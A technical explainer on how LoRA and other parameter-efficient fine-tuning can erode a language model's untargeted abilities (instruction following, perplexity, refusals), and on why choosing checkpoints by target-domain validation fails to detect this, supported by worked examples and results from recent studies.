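# Capability erosion under parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models, and why target-domain validation misses it

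## Adapters, target-domain validation and what can be lost

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) adapts a large language model to one kind of work by training a small set of parameters, often newly added ones, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose a software company uses PEFT to train an 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions on several thousand of the company's answered support tickets. On tickets held out of training, the tuned model's answers are much closer to the support staff's than the original model's were, so the company ships it. A customer then asks for a two-sentence summary in Spanish, which the original model would have written without trouble, and gets five paragraphs of English in the layout of a ticket reply. The model had improved at answering tickets, but the company hadn't tested it on anything else.

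Such a loss is capability erosion, a decline caused by fine-tuning in abilities that the base model had and the fine-tuning did not target. The base model is the model before that fine-tuning, whether it had only been pretrained or had also been trained to follow instructions. Older papers use the term catastrophic forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) reserve that term for the extreme form.

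### How LoRA changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts together with the answers the model ought to give, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. The quantity it pushes down is the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

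where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer. In full fine-tuning every weight of the model may change. That takes a lot of memory, and it leaves the developer with a complete new copy of the model for each task.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest PEFT method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a task requires in a weight matrix has only a few independent directions, even when the matrix itself has thousands. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x of k numbers into an output h = Wx of d numbers. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a second path beside it:

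h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The adapter consists of two matrices, A and B. A has r rows and k columns and maps the input to r numbers. B has d rows and r columns and maps those r numbers to d numbers. The resulting update to the weights is ΔW = (α/r)BA. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can act, and Biderman and colleagues put its usual range at 8 to 64.

At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. The optimiser then changes A and B and leaves W alone. The factor α/r multiplies the whole update, where α is a constant that the developer picks. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, a common optimiser, tuning α does roughly the same thing as tuning the learning rate, and that dividing by r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes.

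A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B hold 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two matrices per layer, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. But the product BA is still a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and in general none of its entries is zero. The low rank limits the directions of the change, but not how many weights it affects or, by itself, how large it can grow.

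After training, the developer can merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the base model. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract the update to recover W, up to rounding error. According to the *LoRA* guide from the software company Hugging Face, its open-source PEFT library has one command that merges the adapter and drops it from memory, and another that merges it but keeps it so that the user can undo the merge.

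LoRA is one of several parameter-efficient methods. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with orthogonal fine-tuning, which multiplies the frozen weights by trained rotations, and with IA³, which rescales the model's internal activations. Prefix methods train extra vectors that precede the input and take up part of the available input length.

### Choosing a model by its score on the target domain

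The target domain is the task or kind of text on which the developer fine-tunes the model, which in the company's case is support tickets. The developer usually splits the target data into training and validation sets, then trains several times with different settings, such as the rank, the learning rate or the choice of matrices that get an adapter, saving checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way. The developer scores each checkpoint on the validation set, using either its loss or a task score such as the share of correct answers, and deploys the best one. This process, called target validation, is necessary because it exposes a model that has memorised its training tickets and handles new ones badly.

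Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, say that practitioners typically select checkpoints by validation loss or accuracy. Their own experiment produced twenty candidate checkpoints for each pairing of a model with a dataset, from two ranks, two choices of layers and five epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on the target task was generally highest at the last epoch, so they expect practitioners to pick those checkpoints.

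By default, common training tools measure less than this workflow needs. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* guide, version 1.12.0 of TRL, the company's library for training language models after pretraining, logs a few quantities every ten steps. These include the loss, the entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability) and the share of tokens for which the model's first guess was right. By default, TRL neither runs an evaluation during training nor returns to the best checkpoint at the end. If the user turns on the latter feature in Hugging Face's more general Trainer, it compares checkpoints by loss unless the user names another metric. A recipe in Hugging Face's *Trainer features* shows how to keep only the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on the evaluation set. In its course for beginners, Hugging Face says that a default run reports the training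 loss every 500 steps, but that this does not tell the user how well the model performs.

Hosted services, which train a model on the customer's behalf, work similarly. On Azure, a validation file is optional. If the customer supplies one, the service periodically computes validation metrics from it, according to Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*. Tessl's *Fine tuning*, a third-party copy of the programming reference for OpenAI's service, lists loss and token accuracy on the training and validation data as the metrics attached to each checkpoint. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* directs customers to curves of the loss at each step.

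All of these numbers are computed on the data the customer uploads, and a customer who wants a better ticket model uploads tickets. The developer has to add any retention test, meaning a test of an ability that the base model had and the fine-tuning did not target. The software seldom prevents this. TRL accepts several named evaluation sets in one run, so the developer could include a file of ordinary text alongside the tickets. It can also score the base model before the first training step to provide a baseline, but that option too is off by default.

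OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start jobs since May 7, 2026, and existing customers will lose the option on January 6, 2027, but models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Some of that work will probably move to open models and libraries like TRL, where developers choose all the tests themselves.

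### Three abilities that can fall separately

Studies of capability erosion mostly measure text prediction, instruction following or refusal.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the validation loss (NLL), which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct next token in held-out text. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If fine-tuning on tickets lowers that probability to 1/5 on newspaper articles, perplexity on newspapers rises to 5. Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so it may have dropped on tickets in the same training run.

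Instruction following means carrying out a request in the form requested. Hugging Face's guide to TRL contains an example of a failure. A small Qwen model, fine-tuned on a set of conversations, is asked to name the capital of France in one word. It replies with a full sentence saying that it is Paris, which is correct but doesn't follow the instruction. The starting model had only been pretrained, so this may not be an ability lost in fine-tuning. It would be if the base model had answered with the single word. IFEval, a common test, consists of instructions like this one, which a program can check without judging quality.

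A safety-trained base model refuses harmful requests, such as one asking how to get into a stranger's car without the key. After fine-tuning on harmless tickets, the same model might list the steps. A refusal test presents many such requests and counts how often the model complies. But refusing is only one way of being safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that a good answer may also explain the dangers and refer the user to help. When they scored the same models for compliance and for harmfulness, the two measures did not match.

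A model can fail one of these tests and still pass the others, because each test misses failures that the others detect. A reply that ignores a word limit is still fluent English, and the model's perplexity on newspaper text need not change. A model can respect every word limit while explaining how to steal the car. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect refusal score but be useless for handling tickets.

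### Why adapters looked safe

Many people expected, with decent reason, that adapters would preserve the base model's abilities, since the original weights are all still there. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work's hypothesis that training so few parameters keeps the model close to where it started, and they did find that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Hugging Face similarly describes the zero starting point as a way for the model to learn new behaviour gradually "without interfering much with the existing model".

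The change is also reversible, whereas full fine-tuning can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the old model. Hugging Face documents that switching off an unmerged adapter gives the base model's output again, and for plain LoRA the match is exact. According to MindNLP, another library that offers LoRA, this fails if the user has also trained the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Some variants, such as LoRA-GA, alter the base weights before training begins, so removing the adapter does not by itself restore the original model.

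Freezing the base weights W preserves the model without the adapter, but when a company deploys an adapter trained on support tickets, its customers use the model with the adapter on. Each adapted layer then computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, whether x came from a ticket or from a request for a summary in Spanish. W still contributes Wx, but later layers receive the sum. The company could switch the adapter off for requests unrelated to tickets, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them, and a customer can ask for both things in one message.

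Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with pretraining only, on 50,000 mathematics examples using rank-16 LoRA. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 35.30% to 44.87%, while the average of three general tests (IFEval, a set of factual questions and a set of reasoning tasks) fell from 46.97% to 34.91%. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed this twelve-point loss. Some of the loss may come from the 1024-token context limit in the general tests, because a model fine-tuned to write long worked solutions could reach the limit before giving a correct answer. Users with a similar limit would still get worse results.

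The loss under LoRA can vary with the training method. At rank 8, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the same model's score on the general tests by 7.75 points. Huang and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, scored by an automatic check. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 11.63 points and the general average by 1.30.

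## Why a validation set from the target domain cannot show losses elsewhere

Testing the mathematics-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on more mathematics problems would not have revealed that its scores on the general tests had fallen. A larger validation set measures mathematical ability more precisely, but the losses were in other abilities.

### What the validation score estimates

Write θ for all the weights of the deployed model, including its adapter, and ℓ(θ; x) for the model's loss on an example x. Let P stand for the target domain, say support tickets, and Q for everything else that customers will ask of the model. Two averages matter to the company:

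T(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ; x) over examples from P

G(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ; x) over examples from Q

T is the target loss and G is the general loss. The validation loss is the mean of ℓ over n held-out tickets. It approaches T as n grows, with typical error proportional to 1/√n. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe such a score as a contract that guarantees something about average performance on future data from the same distribution. The calculation uses no data from Q.

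Two fine-tuned models can have the same T but different G. On 200 tickets, their validation scores may differ slightly by chance. On 200 million tickets, the scores will agree to several decimal places, but the developer still won't know which model has the lower general loss. G is not identifiable from target scores, in the statistical sense that many values of G are compatible with the same scores.

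Two models can have the same validation loss on the target domain but different abilities elsewhere. Such pairs are hard to avoid because even a small adapter has many thousands of trainable parameters, while the validation loss is a single number. D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole line or plane of solutions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They tested for this by changing arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Held-out scores barely changed, but results varied on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. Their concern was models that fail at their own task after deployment, but the same reasoning applies to models that lose earlier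 abilities.

### A worked case with two weights

Suppose fine-tuning can change only two weights, a and b, both measured from their values in the base model, which therefore sits at (0, 0). Let

target loss = (a + b − 1)²

rise in general loss = 0.1a² + 2b²

These formulas could come from a very small model that outputs a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if the input has the corresponding feature and 0 otherwise. Every ticket has both features, and the correct output is 1. In other text the features occur separately, and the correct output is 0. The second feature is twenty times as common there as the first, so errors on it count twenty times as much.

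The base model has a target loss of 1. Gradient descent lowers it by moving each weight against its slope, which is 2(a + b − 1) for both weights. Both start at 0 and have the same slope, so they stay equal. With a step size of 0.1, they move to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and approach 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5), the target loss and both slopes are 0, so the weights stop changing. The general loss has risen by 0.1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.525.

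But every point on the line a + b = 1 has a target loss of 0. Substituting b = 1 − a into the general loss gives a derivative of 0.2a − 4(1 − a), which is zero at a = 20/21 (about 0.952) and b = 1/21 (about 0.048). This point has the lowest general loss on the line, an increase of only 0.095.

| Model | a | b | Target loss | Rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
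| End of gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Cheapest point on the line | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Another point on the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last three models give the same output on every ticket, so they get the same validation score, and a developer who compared their answers one by one would find no difference.

In this example, any model that reduces the target loss to zero must incur a loss of at least 0.095 outside the target domain. The other 0.430 depends on where along the line training ends. D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish failures caused by a real conflict between the training data and later use from failures that a different, equally good solution would have avoided. Validation on the target domain doesn't reveal either kind of failure.

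Real adapters can score nearly the same on the target domain and differently elsewhere. On the mathematics tests of Huang and colleagues, a rank-4 LoRA adapter, a small orthogonal adapter and a rank-8 adapter of the variant DoRA all scored exactly 42.33%. Their general averages were 41.66%, 42.58% and 40.25%, against 46.97% for the base model. The differences among the three adapters are small enough to be chance, since each setting was run only once. The general scores differ more between rank-16 LoRA and rank-8 PiSSA, a variant whose A and B start from the strongest components of W. These two scored 44.87% and 44.53% on mathematics, but 34.91% and 24.78% on the general tests.

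Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that this comparison also gave every method the same learning rate, which may not suit them all. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and ran each one three times. After training on 20,000 coding examples, Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA solved 36.99% of the problems in one coding test and 54.76% in another. With PiSSA it solved 40.45% and 53.88%, so a developer looking at coding scores might reasonably have picked either. Validation loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA, which raises perplexity by about 1.1% and 4.4%. The increase in loss was about four times as large with PiSSA, though modest in both cases.

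Full fine-tuning has the same problem. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports results for two settings used to teach Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. The resulting models' scores differed by 1.03 points on tool use and by 9.27 points on a set of abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

### What the target data leaves unknown

A standard approximation gives a more general account of what decided the toy case. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If Δ is small, then

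G(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ G(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the general loss at the base model, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this expansion to approximate how much a network forgets of one task while learning the next. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, apply it to language models and drop the middle term, because pretraining should end near a minimum of the pretraining loss, where the slope is close to zero. That is reasonable if G is the loss on pretraining text, but if G measures something else, such as instruction following, the slope may not be zero, and a small change could improve G as easily as damage it.

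Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, split the last term into two factors:

rise in general loss ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ

The first factor, ‖Δ‖², is the squared distance the weights moved, and κ is the curvature of the general loss in the direction they moved. In the toy case, gradient descent moved the weights a squared distance of 0.5 in a direction with curvature 2.1. The least damaging point is farther from the base model, at a squared distance of 0.909, but the curvature in that direction is only 0.21. Gradient descent therefore did more than five times as much damage, even though it changed the weights less.

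The developer knows Δ exactly, but G(θ₀), g and H are averages over Q, and the tickets give only the corresponding averages over T. Liu and colleagues estimate the curvature from the model's gradients on pretraining data. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), which uses the expansion for LoRA, that data is unavailable for most foundation models, including Llama 3.2. A developer would have to substitute other text, and the estimate would depend on which text they chose.

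The size of Δ isn't enough to identify the runs that forget badly. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved, using three measures of distance, along with the loss on the new task during training. They saw no noticeable difference in either between the runs that forgot badly and those that didn't.

Curvature can greatly affect how much the pretraining loss rises, even when the target loss is held fixed. Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models with two optimisers, one of which favours weights around which the loss is flat, and then fine-tuned both kinds on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 in the ordinary models and 0.1 in the flatter ones. In their tests, the expansion's predictions were fairly accurate at small fine-tuning learning rates but usually overestimated the damage at large ones. So the expansion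 identifies what a developer would need to know, but it would give only a rough forecast even if H were known. These experiments used full fine-tuning, and the paper leaves adapters as an open question.

### A lower loss with worse behaviour

A target-domain validation set lacks the inputs needed to detect losses in general capability. Even with the right inputs, validation loss can mislead because it doesn't measure the text that a model writes.

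When the loss is computed, the model predicts each token from the correct answer up to that point. When the model answers a customer, it continues its own text, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on coding and found that a lower loss did not reliably mean more working programs. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out answers but lagged in the share of programs that worked. Reinforcement learning produced more working programs but raised the loss above the base model's.

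Averaging the loss over tokens adds to the problem. In a 200-token reply, a single token might decide whether the customer gets a refund. If model A gives the correct decision a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.3, B's loss on that token is about 1.1 higher, which adds only 0.0055 to its average loss per token. B would still have the lower average loss if it gave each of the other 199 tokens a probability just 0.6% higher than A does. Over a conversation with four such decisions, A would get all of them right about 66% of the time and B less than 1% of the time.

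*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) may describe a case like this. The researchers drew a flowchart for booking a trip, with 14 steps and several branches, and used a larger model to write 1,912 conversations that follow it. They then trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on the conversations, using full fine-tuning in one run and LoRA in others. On 50 held-out conversations, rank-32 LoRA had a lower loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 versus 0.89). Each model also talked to simulated customers in 200 scenarios, and a judge model scored how correctly it carried out the procedure, from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning averaged 4.11 and LoRA 2.54. The LoRA model brought 99% of its conversations to an end, but tended to do so by skipping decisions, missing required information or finishing too soon.

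The result is less certain than it looks from those numbers. A second judge, GPT-4.1, ranked the models in the same order but scored them much closer together, at 4.32 and 3.64. It is also unclear which LoRA checkpoint the judges scored. LoRA's loss was lowest after the third epoch and had climbed to 0.86 by the sixth, but the paper lists the judged LoRA models as trained for 20 epochs. If the judges scored the last checkpoint, its loss could easily have been above 0.89, and the mismatch would disappear. The team also tried only one learning rate for LoRA and one family of models.

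Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA failed because procedures require high-rank changes. On the booking task, the best rank-128 approximation captures only 42.5% of the full fine-tuning update, measured by squared size, so a rank-128 adapter couldn't have copied that update. A different update might still have worked, because one task can have many solutions, as the toy case shows.

LoRA's lower loss in this study also seems unusual. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 matched pairs, and full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in every pair. Within a single training recipe, lower validation loss went with better judged quality, so validation loss remains useful there. The relation did not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen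 models of similar size on some tasks but still got lower scores from the judges.

The problem occurs in booking trips, the task the models were trained for, so it is not capability erosion. A company could find it within the target domain by having the model hold whole conversations and scoring them.

### A score without a baseline

A developer who runs a general test can still miss a loss by testing only the fine-tuned model. When Huang and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on mathematics, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general tests fell from 53.03% to 37.55%. Llama lost more than Qwen did, but its final score was still higher than Qwen's 34.91%.

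A developer who compares checkpoints only with each other can even miss a failure on the target task. Huang and colleagues trained four LoRA adapters on mathematics for the Llama model, and all four scored between 24.07% and 25.90% in mathematics, below the base model's 27.80%. Picking the best of the four would still have made the model worse at mathematics.

### Limits of the argument

Overfitting, or memorising the training tickets, is a separate failure that target validation does catch, because the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. O'Neill and colleagues saw this after about two epochs on their customers' datasets. The toy case contains no overfitting, because the developer knows the target loss exactly, yet the general loss still rises. Stopping before overfitting starts therefore doesn't protect against losses outside the target domain. Joshi and colleagues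 found that severe forgetting began early in training, and concluded that cutting the number of epochs wouldn't prevent it.

The argument weakens when the two domains overlap. A model that could no longer understand English would do badly on English tickets, so validation would detect a general collapse. Such a collapse occurred with PiSSA in one of Huang and colleagues' runs on the Llama model, where the general average fell from 53.03% to 9.74% and accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.80% to 0.67%.

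Even when the target domain includes some examples of another capability, the average validation loss only weakly limits the loss on those examples. Suppose requests for Spanish summaries account for a share s of the tokens in the target domain, and the average validation loss is T. Because loss is never negative, the average loss on the Spanish requests can't exceed T/s. With s = 0.02 and T = 0.5, the limit is 25. A model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, so the limit doesn't rule out performance worse than guessing. The developer would learn more by scoring the Spanish requests separately, though 500 validation tickets might contain only ten of them.

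*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) claims that validation inside a domain is unreliable for choosing models to use outside it "without further assumptions". Overlap is one such assumption. Another would be that an observed pattern holds. For example, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting tends to grow with the KL divergence from the base model on target inputs (how far the output probabilities have moved), although *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation.

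Mixing other text into the validation set helps only partly. Suppose the validation loss in the toy case gave 90% weight to the ticket loss and 10% to the rise in general loss. The end of gradient descent would score 0.0525, and the point that fits the tickets with the smallest rise in general loss would score 0.0095, so the developer would correctly pick the second. But anyone watching the combined loss during training would see it fall from the base model's 0.9 to 0.0525 and conclude that everything had improved, while the general loss was rising. Reporting the two parts separately solves this, but doesn't help with abilities that neither part tests.

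Target-domain validation can miss a loss, but that is no reason to think a loss has occurred. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same coding data as Llama, Qwen's cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia text rose by between 0.0016 and 0.0043 across six methods, an increase in perplexity of less than half a percent. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B model trained to write code in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, using QLoRA, which is LoRA on a compressed base model. Its score fell by 2.6 points on a broad knowledge test, by 1.5 points on 200 mathematics problems, and by 0.6 points, or one problem, on 164 programming problems. The paper attributes these small drops to QLoRA training only 0.5% of the parameters, but Huang and colleagues' rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B had about the same share, and that model lost far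 more.

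## How choosing settings by target score changes what is lost

When developers use the validation score to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the checkpoint, those choices also affect how much of its other abilities the deployed model loses.

### A rule with no weight on retention

Suppose a developer trains one model for each setting s, with weights θₛ, and computes its loss V(θₛ) on held-out tickets. Target validation picks

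s* = the setting with the lowest V(θₛ)

The general loss G does not appear in this rule. If one model has a validation loss of 0.500 and another has 0.501, the developer deploys the first, even if it can no longer write Spanish.

A developer who looks only at the target loss will pursue the last small gain on the target, even when it adds a lot to the general loss. In the example with two weights, gradient descent ended with both weights at 0.5 and a rise of 0.525 in the general loss. Stopping when both weights were 0.45 would have reduced the target loss to 0.01, achieving 99% of the possible improvement, and the general loss would have risen by 0.425, which is 19% less. This happens because the target loss is nearly flat close to its minimum, while the general loss is still climbing.

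Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a relation under which target validation would pick the most forgetful model every time. The base model was Llama 2 7B chat, which already followed instructions. Kalajdzievski trained LoRA adapters of six ranks, from 8 to 256, for 260 steps on one of two datasets: OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or the text of 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's on Wikipedia text. This is the ordinary loss, except that the base model's predicted token takes the place of the real next token. Straight lines fitted the results well:

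OpenOrca: forgetting ≈ 2.05 − 1.73 × fine-tuning loss (R² = 0.945)

News: forgetting ≈ 3.13 − 1.06 × fine-tuning loss (R² = 0.974)

The slopes are negative, so forgetting increased as fine-tuning loss fell. On OpenOrca, each 0.1 reduction in fine-tuning loss added about 0.17 to the forgetting measure. The results for all ranks fell close to the same line, and Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer who wants a given target loss cannot avoid the forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters.

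That conclusion is too strong for fine-tuning in general. The runs differed in rank and number of steps, so the lines don't show what another learning rate, schedule or optimiser would do at the same target loss. Kalajdzievski also found that the lines tended to underestimate forgetting for other fine-tuning methods and for very different numbers of trained parameters. The measure also counts every change from the base model as forgetting, including improvements. In a separate test, a model trained on OpenOrca gave the base model's answer to only 67.2% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%.

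### Two epochs or eight

O'Neill and colleagues measured both task quality and instruction following over much longer training. They work for Baseten, which hosts models for customers, and their four datasets come from customers' tasks in security, leasing, support and documentation. For each training example, a model drafted an answer and revised it until it passed an evaluator built with the customer. The data are therefore unusually clean, but the same evaluator later judged the fine-tuned models, so a high task score partly reflects training on answers it had already approved.

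Their main experiment trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for one epoch, and they chose the settings by validation loss. For LoRA with rank 64 and α = 32, the best learning rate was about 10⁻³ at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Validation loss ruled out the highest rate they tried, 3×10⁻³. All 38 runs that failed to improve on the base model were LoRA runs at that rate. Selecting by target loss therefore led them to a default that was only about a third of a rate at which training sometimes failed.

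Below that limit, the target loss differed little between adapters. Halving α raised it by 0.002 to 0.008, and cutting the rank from 64 to 8 raised it by 0.006 to 0.010. O'Neill and colleagues ran no other tests on the adapters in that comparison, so they chose the default based on differences of less than 1% in target perplexity. Nobody knows whether the slightly worse settings would have preserved more of the base model's abilities.

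They measured how closely validation loss tracks judged quality in 220 fine-tuned models, all versions of Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which would be −1 if every reduction in loss came with a higher judged score. With the base model and training method fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

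This agreement did not hold when they trained for longer. They ran separate trainings of one, two, four and eight epochs, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs, then rose by 40–120% on the harder tasks, while the judged task score held steady or improved through eight epochs. A developer selecting by loss would therefore stop at about two epochs, but could reasonably choose eight if selecting by the judged score.

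The two choices can have very different effects on instruction following. The untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 on IFEval, obeying every instruction in 78% of prompts. With full fine-tuning on the support data, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. This was a severe case, but IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. Scores stayed flat on the extraction tasks, where they were already low.

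O'Neill and colleagues say that fine-tuning at all causes most of the erosion and that extra epochs add to it. The support run shows the opposite pattern, with a drop of about 0.05 in the first two epochs and 0.39 in the next six. Whether fine-tuning at all or training for extra epochs causes more erosion seems to depend on the task.

O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA lowered IFEval scores about as much as full fine-tuning did at the same number of epochs. When they trained adapters on 10,000 and 15,000 examples, IFEval fell between one and four epochs in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average. Each score came from only 50 prompts and could easily be off by several points, but that would not explain such a consistent fall. Replacing a second pass over 5,000 examples with 5,000 new ones lowered validation loss by an average of 16% across the comparisons at equal training length. New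 data is therefore a better use of the same amount of training, if the customer has it.

The losses also reached the other customers' tasks. O'Neill and colleagues took the models with the most epochs and scored each one on all four tasks:

| Task scored | Change in judged score from the base model |
|---|---|
| The task used for training, if documentation, support or security | +0.32 to +0.66 |
| The task used for training, if leasing | Small gain |
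| Each of the other three tasks | −0.05 to −0.44 |

All twelve scores on tasks outside the training data fell. The largest drops were on leasing, where the base model already did well and so its scores could fall furthest. The scores are averages that include LoRA and full fine-tuning, measured after eight epochs of training, far more than a developer who selects by loss would use.

### Equal target scores with different schedules and optimisers

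The learning-rate schedule matters as well as the number of epochs. O'Neill and colleagues repeated one eight-epoch run of Qwen3-8B on the support data with a constant learning rate instead of one that decays towards the end. Validation loss was 0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with decay, but IFEval was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. A developer who compared losses would therefore have picked the worse model. Comparing judged task scores would have prevented the mistake, because the constant-rate model scored lower.

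This was a single probe. It was probably a LoRA run, since the 0.39 for the decaying rate doesn't match the 0.34 from full fine-tuning on the same data. If so, LoRA and full fine-tuning lost nearly the same amount after eight epochs.

The optimiser made a smaller difference. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual choice, with Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of its update across directions. They used full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B for one epoch and selected each learning rate by validation loss. Muon's loss was at most 0.012 lower, and the judged task scores differed by 0.015 on average, too small a difference to be meaningful with 200 test examples. Models trained with Muon scored higher on IFEval for all four fine-tuning datasets, by 0.09 on average. It is unknown whether this would also happen with LoRA.

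Muon also ended in flatter regions of the target loss. O'Neill and colleagues estimated sharpness, the opposite of flatness, from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities on held-out target examples. Near a minimum, this estimate indicates how much small random changes to the trained weights would raise the target loss. Sharpness did not reliably improve predictions of task quality beyond validation loss, but it was related to instruction following. Among the eight models from the optimiser comparison, its rank correlation with IFEval was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for validation loss.

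The evidence for using this flatness measure as a warning sign is thin, although a developer could compute it without any general data. Models trained with Muon were flatter and scored higher on IFEval for every dataset, so the pattern across the eight models may mostly reflect the difference between two optimisers. In the epoch experiment, the correlation between sharpness and IFEval at a fixed loss was only −0.19. Sharper models there also tended to have higher task scores, with a correlation of 0.34, so choosing by task score would tend to favour models with lower IFEval scores.

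### Requiring a model to beat its base on everything

A developer can make retention one of the criteria for choosing settings. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) kept a configuration only if it outperformed the base model on every target measure and every retention test.

Their base model was Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions. They trained rank-32 adapters for one epoch on 200,000 financial headlines. Each answer contained only the event type, as labelled by a larger Qwen model. The search varied α, the highest and lowest learning rates, the warm-up length and one of Adam's constants, for a total of 432 training runs. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, so 432 could mean 144 configurations trained three times each, or 432 configurations before counting seeds. Five configurations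 passed, which is 3.5% of 144 or 1.2% of 432.

| Measure | Base model | Five passing configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written labels | 0.773 | 0.800–0.807 |
| Correct label ranked as most probable | 0.526 | 0.799–0.844 |
| IFEval | 0.843 | 0.843–0.848 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 0.622 | 0.625–0.628 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.527 | 0.530–0.545 |

The five models improved on headlines and lost nothing measurable on the other tests. Four of them used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, and four used α = 8.

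The retention scores are probably slightly too high, because Ashkboos and colleagues used those same scores to choose the models. Three evaluations of the unchanged base model gave standard deviations of 0.011 on IFEval and 0.044 on GPQA. A fine-tuned model that had lost nothing would have only about an even chance of beating the base on either test. Their rule therefore rejects many harmless models, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that more than 95% of the configurations damaged the model. The models that pass do so partly by chance, and a new retention test on the five winners would give a fairer estimate. Ashkboos and colleagues list scores only for the five that passed at this stage, so it is unclear how much the others lost.

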